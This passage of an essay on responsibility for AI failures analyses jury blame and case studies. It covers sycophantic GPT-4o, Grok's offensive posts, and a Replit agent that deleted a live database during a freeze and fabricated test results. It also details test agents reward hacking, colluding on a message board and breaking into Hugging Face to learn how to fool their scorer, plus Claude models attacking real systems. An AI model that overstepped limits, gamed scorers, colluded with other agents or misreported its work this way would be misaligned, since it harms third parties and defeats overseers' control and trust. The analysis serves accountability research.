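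In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or the victim. Dividing the AI's share in proportion to the others' shares would also raise everyone's percentage, so this result is less striking than it sounds. In 26 of the 95 answers where Nguyen and colleagues could correct for this, the user or victim still received more than a proportional share. A judge could reduce the problem by telling jurors from the start to count the AI's conduct as the deployer's, much as courts often add an employee's fault to the employer's. Nguyen and colleagues discuss this approach but do not fully endorse it.

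Real juries have also held the nearest human responsible. After two trials over Tesla's driver-assistance software, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Carrier Management (2023) that jurors still saw the person in the driver's seat as "where the buck stops". In a 2025 case against Tesla, a driver had dropped his phone, looked for it on the floor and run a stop sign at 65 miles per hour, killing a bystander. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the jury found him 67% responsible, and that in most states a driver with that share of the fault could not have recovered anything for his own injuries.

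But the jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, and the judge let them stand. The percentage of fault that jurors assign to a company evidently does not reflect everything they think about its conduct.

### Why popular judgement does not settle the matter

Carro and Lagnado point out that courts often rely on common sense to decide what counts as a cause, so it is useful to know how people apply it to AI. Stuart and Kneer add that even mistaken blame can come to matter morally and legally if enough people share it. Neither point shows that the blame is deserved. Awad and colleagues worry that juries could be too lenient towards faulty machines that share control with people, and suggest that national safety laws might work better than regulation through lawsuits.

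Blaming someone for failing to do what people generally cannot do is especially hard to defend. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that the state has no good basis for condemning a driver who fails to prevent such a crash if humans typically lack the speed and attention to do so. People are entitled not to have the state label them wrongdoers when they have done nothing wrong. The participants in Beckers and colleagues' study who blamed the driver recognised his reduced ability, so telling them more about it might not change their minds.

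Carro and Lagnado's fifth experiment is also a problem for followers of Strawson, who might reply that these experiments reveal something about responsibility itself because responsibility depends on people's practices of blame. An AI agent usually has a language model and a tool whether or not anyone mentions them, so the stories with one AI and with two components could describe the same event. Brown's request and the losses were the same in both. If he deserves a rating of 50, he does not deserve 25 merely because someone described the software in more detail. The bookkeeper's lawyer would have good reason to describe the language model, the browser and the ledger software to the jury separately, while the florist's lawyer, if she was suing the bookkeeper, would call them all "the assistant".

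## Product failures traced to the layer where they began

Participants who read the stories about Henry Brown learned exactly what he, the AI and the developer had each done. When a real product fails, somebody first has to find out who did what. Four unusually well-documented failures each began at a different layer: the objective, the training signal, the system prompt and the user's instruction.

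### A health score that predicted bills

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose who gets them. Industry estimates suggest that such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest. The tool's stated goal was to find people with complex health needs. Its developers used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year.

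The software predicted costs well. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But cost is a poor measure of illness when some people get less care than others. At the hospital in the study, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically put a patient forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above that score with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of those put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

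To find the cause, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illness. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. When it changed only the target, to a mixture of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients at the same score fell by 84%. Changing the target alone is an intervention in Halpern's sense, and the result is strong evidence that the original target caused most of the bias.

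Doctors decided whether to enrol many of the patients the software flagged. This was supposed to be a check on the software, but it made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2%, compared with 18.3% if staff had chosen at random among people with similar scores, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing the sickest people within each band of scores would have raised it to 26.9%.

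Researchers had known for at least two decades that American medicine spends less on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill. Anyone who considered that fact alongside the prediction target could have foreseen the result. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 discussion of the case, suggests that the data scientists may not have realised how far unequal access to care would distort a measure based on cost, that compliance staff may not have known how to test for it, and that doctors may not have known what a low score could hide. If so, several groups contributed to the failure, which makes it a problem of many hands.

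The manufacturer had some defence. The programmes exist partly to save money, and an industry review of the ten most widely used tools judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. But as Abungu points out, courts have often found an industry's usual practice careless. The defence is weaker for anyone who makes the same choice now, because *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. In 2020 Congress asked a federal agency to review the use of race and ethnicity in health algorithms, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. That review might not catch a case like this, because the software never used race.

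### An update that rewarded flattery

OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT partly on reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the result. It publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

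The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it wrote them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

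OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) blames a combination of changes, which also included better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. Together, OpenAI believes, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI has not published the weights it used, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins:

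honest: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72

flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

If a second change raises that share to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. Neither change would have done this alone, and it could happen without anyone lowering the score for honesty.

In a case like that, no single edit causes the failure by itself, but this does little to reduce OpenAI's responsibility, because it made all the changes and each would be a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1.

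OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had research under way on emotional reliance, but the release process did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said before release that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. But the model scored well on automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI released it and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

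The trial with users was a weak check, because if people reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training, they will probably do the same in a trial. The testers' impressions were the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval or on tests designed for other problems, but they were too vague to show that anyone at OpenAI was reckless. Negligence is easier to argue, because the company had written down that it did not want sycophancy and then did not measure it.

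OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company knew the update had a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

### Three lines in Grok's instructions

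Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of X, the social network Musk also owns, can tag Grok in a post, and it replies publicly. Over the Fourth of July weekend in 2025, xAI added an instruction to Grok's published system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*. Late on 7 July, xAI also changed some code, which accidentally brought retired instructions back into use, according to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

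The next day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames, sometimes without prompting. Jewish Insider reported that Grok also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into one user's home and sexually assaulting him.

xAI looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing or altering parts of a system to see whether the behaviour changes. It identified three lines. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In xAI's explanation, these led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to echo whatever hate speech was already in a thread.

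In August, xAI's head of legal affairs told members of Congress that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple", and that the underlying model was unaffected. The reactivation may well have been an accident. But somebody had written the three lines of instructions on purpose, even if xAI no longer wanted them, and Grok reflected the tone of the posts it was answering, as the lines specified.

Musk's remarks fit badly with the claim about the model. He first said that Grok had been too compliant with users, and then that xAI was fixing a "system prompt regression". Two days later he wrote that his team had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Wendling, 2025, *Bacon joins probe into Musk and Grok AI over allegations of antisemitism*). Both explanations could be right. If the posts stopped when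 xAI removed the lines, then the lines were a but-for cause, but so was any training that made Grok likely to praise Hitler in order to be engaging. Giving the same three lines to other companies' models would test this. If those models were merely rude, Grok's training would explain much of the difference.

A New York Times test provides independent evidence that the wording of Grok's prompts affects its answers. The newspaper asked Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. Instructions such as "be politically incorrect" moved its answers to the right, especially on government and economics, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. This shift falls far short of Nazism, so the test supports only the general claim that wording matters.

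The same symptom can also have a different cause. A week after the posts, xAI said that its newer model, Grok 4, had started searching the web when people asked for its surname and had found the joke about MechaHitler there (quoted in Willison, 2025). Someone who saw only the answers could not have distinguished this fault from the earlier one.

xAI had good reason to expect trouble with its prompts. In February 2025, users found that Grok had been told to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed individual employees both times. After the May incident it promised to publish its prompts, review changes more strictly and set up round-the-clock monitoring, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* describes.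 A rule about who may edit the prompt might not have helped in July, if the old lines returned through a change to other code. Testing the finished bot on a few hostile threads probably would have.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported complaints about the new published instructions on the morning of 8 July, about seven hours before xAI switched the bot off. Users complained of political slant, a much milder problem than what followed. xAI says it noticed the bad responses that morning, but the update stayed live for 16 hours, until about three in the afternoon in California. If "morning" means Californian time, as it does elsewhere in xAI's statement, Grok kept posting for at least three hours after the company knew of the problem, so whether xAI could have foreseen the harm is not at issue for those hours.

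### A freeze that stopped nothing

Unlike the bookkeeper in the invoice case, who told her assistant too little, Jason Lemkin told his a great deal. Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out a Replit AI agent in July 2025 that builds applications from ordinary-language requests. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system was to change. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), the agent also had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

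Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did. The AI Incident Database's entry on Replit adds that the agent reportedly also made up test results and data.

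Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, and that this "should never be possible". Within days the company began automatically separating the database an agent works on from the one customers depend on. It also improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not act. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Replit intended to enforce freeze commands in future.

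These repairs show that Replit thought the fault lay in the deployment settings. Lemkin's freeze was only a sentence in the agent's context, and nothing enforced it. The user's instruction was the layer that failed, but the deployment settings had relied on it to restrain the agent, which no instruction can do reliably. A clearer rule would not necessarily have helped, as with the cheating models in AISI's tests.

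Replit did not explain why the agent broke the rule. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it generated the explanation that it had "panicked" after some queries came back empty. Several news reports repeated this almost as a confession. It is poor evidence of the cause, because the agent was producing a plausible answer to an accusing question and had just been wrong about whether the data could be restored. Lemkin told Fortune that he would not repeat the mistake of believing the agent.

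This harm was foreseeable without predicting how an AI would behave. Software teams have long kept experimental work away from live data, because people also delete things by mistake. Replit was in a much better position than Lemkin to enforce that separation, since it controlled what the agent could access. Lemkin had done roughly what a careful user could do through instructions, although he might also have kept valuable data out of an experiment.

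### How the four compare

| Failure | Time to find the cause | One identifiable human edit? | Warning beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health score | Years | One design choice, which was standard in the industry | Published research on unequal spending |
| GPT-4o | Eight days, for a tentative explanation | No, several changes combined | Testers thought the model felt slightly off |
| Grok | Four days | One code change that revived three lines, according to xAI | Two earlier prompt failures that year |
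| Replit agent | Two days for the missing barrier; never for the agent's choice | No, a safeguard was missing | None reported about this product, but the risk was well known |

In these cases the evidence is clearest for the objective, even though it is the layer furthest from the patients who missed out. The agent's decision to delete the database is still unexplained, although it came moments before the loss. Unlike that decision, the prediction target and the lines in Grok's prompt were chosen or written by people, so other people could change them and see what happened.

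The bias in the health score took years to find because no one was looking for it. A patient who did not get a place could not see that a healthier stranger had got one, whereas Grok's posts were public and Lemkin noticed that his database was missing. Such a delay does not excuse a company, since the manufacturer needed only its own data to confirm the bias once the researchers told it what to look for.

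The warnings also differed in usefulness. Research on unequal spending pointed directly to a precaution, predicting illness instead of cost. The "slightly off" warning gave OpenAI reason only to wait and investigate. On Dobbs's view of foreseeability, the designers at the most distant layer therefore had the most useful warning, even though they did not know which patients would suffer.

### What a company's own account leaves out

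Only the health study was independent of the company involved. Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the study, and a hospital gave them the scores, claims and medical records. They point out that outsiders can usually measure an unfair result but only guess at its cause, because companies don't disclose the training data and objective function.

For the other three failures, the public knows only what the companies chose to publish. OpenAI's first explanation said little more than that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin", and was delighted when a much fuller one followed three days later. Even the second explanation doesn't include measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, or an experiment that removes users' ratings but keeps the other changes.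 OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. Its account is still unusually candid, because the detail about the testers made the company look worse.

xAI has left a more important question open. A bipartisan group of senators and representatives asked whether tests before the updates of May and July had shown any signs of antisemitism, and if so why the company had released them (Rosen, Lankford and colleagues, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). The answer could make the difference between negligence and recklessness. Senator Rosen's office later quoted her as saying that xAI had failed to answer any of the letter's questions, although it did reply to a separate letter from members of the House. Nor can outsiders easily check how much X's own posts contributed. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives the company a score of zero for disclosing which data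 from its products it uses in training.

A company also has some choice about which cause to name. A bug and bad training data may both have contributed to a failure, but a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to name the bug. A bug sounds like an accident that has already been fixed, while bad training data raises questions about every other answer the model gives.

Outside records do not make up for this, because they mostly repeat news reports. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), whose summary is labeled as AI-generated, gives "permanent data loss" as a reason for listing the incident, although Lemkin had recovered the data.

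Failures that are never explained are the hardest omission to correct. A company that finds three bad lines in a prompt can delete them and report what it found. A company that changes several things and sees its model stop misbehaving has much less to report, and if the customer never noticed the problem, it may write nothing. Published post-mortems will therefore make failures look easier to trace to a human decision than they are. Matthias could fairly say that the cases that best support his argument are the least likely to be published.

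## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents, and it said so publicly a day later.

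This failure left a much fuller record than the four product failures, and outsiders have checked part of it. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a separate account published the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Readers can use the two reports to trace the harm from the agents' decisions back to choices that people made months earlier.

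### What OpenAI asked for

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. Each task specifies a weakness in a program, which the agent must use to obtain and submit a secret piece of text called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests before releasing a model to find out what safeguards it will need. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another.

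No person asked for an attack on Hugging Face, and the agents' instructions weren't vague, unlike the bookkeeper's three words. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that an agent should use only the specified weakness and would fail if it used any other route. The public cannot check the exact wording because OpenAI did not publish the instructions, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

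Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task without doing the task. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's scoring was looser than the instructions and did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But the agents had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded from it that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool that scorer.

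### Why the agents went ahead

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised in a shared system that OpenAI provided for another purpose. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

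Most of the discussion on the board concerned tasks that seemed hopeless. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(93 / 198) ÷ (7 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task may still be possible, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be done with the specified weakness. If this estimate is right, models must have found the flags for at least 70 of the 700 solved tasks by some other route. The agents also became more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work, and it had given some of them far larger budgets than its customers can buy.

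Many of the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another called the attack out of scope but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues looked for this recognition in only 10 to 30 transcripts, so they cannot say how common it was. They found no agent that decided hacking Hugging Face was part of the test.

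Ethical concerns rarely changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part. Another asked the board for permission to email a researcher about access to some data. The break-in was already under way, but a third agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human to what the others were doing, but none did.

The remark about peers fits Vaid's finding that agents cheat far more often after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

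The two reports disagree about the agents' main motive. OpenAI writes that they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues think that most of them wanted information about the scorer, since the agents could already produce the flags. To test this, they had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The reasoning of 97 agents showed an interest in the scorer and that of 89 showed an interest in solutions or in other agents' attempts, so at least 86 showed both. The scorer was the primary motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%.

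These figures are rough, because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully and consider the two motives hard to separate. The difference still affects which precautions would have helped. Keeping answers out of places the agents might reach could have helped if they wanted only the answers, but it would have done little to stop agents that already had the flags and were trying to disguise how they got them. Giving those agents tasks they could complete, or letting them report an impossible task without losing marks, seems more promising.

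### What OpenAI had switched off

OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it gives its customers. Removing the filters that block dangerous hacking requests made sense, because they would have hidden how capable the models were. But the agents also lacked the system prompt from OpenAI's coding product, which tells a model to stay within bounds, and the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen.

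After the attack, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise systems outside an ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, adding the production system prompt and the software that normally surrounds the model could reduce the rate to less than a hundredth of its original level. A reduction that large would have left about seven attackers instead of 700, with far fewer peers to imitate.

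This is the best causal evidence in either report, because OpenAI changed the settings and measured the result. It also weakens the idea that the model's choice of means was beyond anyone's control. A prompt about staying within bounds should not have interfered much with measuring whether an agent could exploit the specified weakness. But the agents spent days trying to get around the instruction they already had about which weakness to use, so OpenAI could not have relied on a prompt alone.

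### What training had rewarded

OpenAI also reviewed the training of the main research model and found that the training had rewarded agents for using routes nobody intended. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with an "updated" time of noon on 22 April 2025, on a social media site that ran only on the training system. The interface had no function for setting the time. The agent explored the machine and found that it had far more control over it than OpenAI had intended. It used this control to change the time, and received a reward because the post now showed the right time.

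In another task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it exactly and was rewarded for a perfect match. Both cases are reward hacking, because the score, like the invoice formula, measured only the result and not how it was achieved.

During part of one training run that helped produce the model, agents probed their surroundings more and more often. They communicated without permission at about the same rate overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it thinks this led them to collaborate even when the tool was switched off. It had also trained this model to be unusually persistent.

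Nobody at OpenAI intended to reward break-ins. The company says it has so many training problems that faulty tools and small configuration errors make it hard to ensure each one can be solved as intended. It also says developers often want a model to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones. That difficulty may excuse some borderline cases, but taking over a machine to change the time on a post is not borderline.

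The evidence about training is weaker than the evidence about the system prompt. The rising rates fit the idea that the rewards taught the behaviour, but OpenAI did not train a second model without the faulty tasks for comparison. In the health-score case, Obermeyer and colleagues did make such a comparison, changing only the objective. A similar experiment on a model this large would be expensive, but without one nobody can say how much these rewards contributed to the attack.

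### What people at OpenAI knew, and when

Most of OpenAI's discoveries about training came after the attack. Some warnings came earlier, and OpenAI's own report gives their dates:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training met tasks they could not complete, and began leaving notes for one another | OpenAI does not mention anyone noticing |
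| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | At about this time, an internal team saw an agent using the notes, and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym scanned OpenAI's internal network | After an alert, staff traced the activity to the test and its message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy use crashed the shared system | Staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it, and took it offline |
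| 7 July | – | With the system rebuilt and the known flaws blocked, testing resumed |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet and started a new message board | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not connect the attack with its agents until 20 July |

The first message board began with a fairly harmless note from an agent that needed a missing file: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Anyone who read it in May could reasonably have failed to foresee an attack on another company. But by 5 July, staff knew that agents taking this test had seized control of a system they were only supposed to use.

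OpenAI has a reasonable answer for some of this. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alert about one of them scanning a network would look less alarming than the same alert from an office computer. After the discovery of 5 July, OpenAI rebuilt the system, removed the shared credentials from new work and restricted what agents could request. The agents then used a different flaw, which nobody had known about.

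But the repairs closed particular holes, and the larger problem was that the agents were looking for holes. Two days after discovering the problem, OpenAI let the same sort of agents start the same test again. Delaying the test until someone had read a sample of their reasoning would have been a small inconvenience compared with what followed. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

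The knowledge was also scattered. Staff identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about it or its significance on 5 and 6 July. This is the problem of many hands inside a single company. It makes recklessness hard to prove, because the people who decided to resume the test may not have known about the earlier warnings. It is a much weaker defence against a charge of negligence, because a company can decide who has to tell whom.

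Senior executives may have received another warning. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed them months before the attack, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The newspaper saw the emails, but it did not name the employees, and their concern was about monitoring in general. If the report is accurate, it is stronger evidence of recklessness than anything OpenAI has published, because it suggests that executives knew about the weakness and accepted it to meet a deadline.

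### "Rare and unexpected"

OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The three it names are impossible tasks in the test, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that led other agents away from their goal.

None of these was rare in July. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, so about 2,200 of every 10,000 agents would have faced an unsolved task if they were spread evenly across the test. OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model to persist. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May.

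The three events were each common, and they were connected, which made them more likely to happen together. An agent with an impossible task keeps working and looks for another way. The longer it looks, the more likely it is to find the message board, where other agents in the same position are sharing ideas. Multiplying the three probabilities as if the events were independent would badly underestimate the risk, and Hilbert warns against doing the same for the layers.

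OpenAI's phrase is fairer as a description of the attack's scale. OpenAI calls it the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents, and hardly anyone would have predicted that 700 of them would organise themselves to break into Hugging Face in particular. But by 5 July agents taking this test had already attacked one of OpenAI's own systems, so it was much easier to predict that they might attack others. California has since sued OpenAI, so a court may have to decide how detailed a prediction to require.

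Later events also make "rare" harder to defend. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had run another message board on a public German wiki. OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents that month, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents escaped a secure test environment again despite the improvements made after July. OpenAI disclosed another four incidents in October. It rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover and disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

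OpenAI learned about these incidents after the July attack, so they cannot show that it should have expected the attack. They do suggest that the underlying behaviour was more common than the August report implied. OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight is a fair explanation for the May notes but a poor one for the events of 27 June and 5 July, which staff investigated at the time.

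### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. OpenAI gave them transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and nine of its researchers spoke with them in some depth. Outsiders had far less access to the Grok and Replit failures.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation, defining its period as 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded the events of May, how training had produced the behaviour, how effective the safeguards were and OpenAI's own response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators say the removals did not affect their conclusions except where they noted it. The investigators could not run the main model themselves.

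There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to find patterns and select passages. They found that the copies made mistakes and tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. They say they cannot rule out deliberate deception.

The outside study is therefore good evidence about what the agents did and wrote in July, but the public has only OpenAI's account of what happened at the layers where its employees made most of the decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report includes almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words and none of its employees' reasoning. The employees' reasoning is more important for judging fault, because nobody outside OpenAI knows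 why staff thought the run could continue on 27 June, and the answer might make that decision look either sensible or careless.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two had worked on its investigation of the attack, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports conflicting accounts of the reason. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says all three had broken its rules on handling information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the attack. Whatever the reason, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious with outside investigators, who depend on their help.

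### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. It found four break-ins by Claude models, and reported three in July and the fourth in September. In each test, Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environments, built by an outside company called Irregular, were connected to the internet by mistake.

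One cause in these cases was therefore an ordinary human error. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes it to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Someone could have prevented it by checking the connection before the tests began, without predicting anything about AI. The instructions made the error worse because they did not specify which systems the models could attack. OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier to reach the internet, whereas Claude already had access, although Anthropic had told it that it had none.

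The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. It kept writing that it was in a simulation.
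- **An internal research model** broke into another organisation's systems, then realised that they were real and stopped.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems in January after it had been unable to abandon its task. Anthropic has not yet studied this incident as closely as the others.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, largely because Claude had written that everything it met was simulated. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in a more thorough assessment in September, which found biased reasoning (the models interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue) and recklessness (they were willing to risk harm to finish a task). The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. The same caution applies to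 both accounts of the OpenAI agents' motives, which rely heavily on the agents' written reasoning.

Experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript support the revised view. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the transcript, edited to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something seriously harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These tests cannot show exactly how the newer models would behave on the real internet, particularly since they attacked only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

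Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so the connection was a but-for cause. But the internal research model had the same kind of access and stopped, which suggests access did not make the harm inevitable. Its stopping may have been luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points. The human error is easier to identify and prove, and a company might be tempted to treat it as the whole explanation, as Anthropic nearly did in July.

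Anthropic found no sign that Claude had worked with other agents or tried to hide what it was doing. Here again a company was assessing its own product, though METR has agreed to investigate independently, with broader access than it had at OpenAI. The search also shows how easily such incidents go unnoticed. The January break-in was discovered only in August, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected the attacks.

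OpenAI says one of its models also attacked a real website because an environment run by Irregular was mistakenly connected to the internet, as in Anthropic's tests. Irregular could have checked the connection, and so could either customer. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible rule for engineers, but it does not settle how the companies should share the cost of the damage.

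## Court rulings and statutes

A company facing a claim for damage can argue that its system, not a person, did the harm. Air Canada made a similar argument in a dispute over a few hundred dollars, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight for his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because its policy required him to apply before flying. Moffatt went to a civil tribunal in British Columbia, which summarized Air Canada's position as being that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

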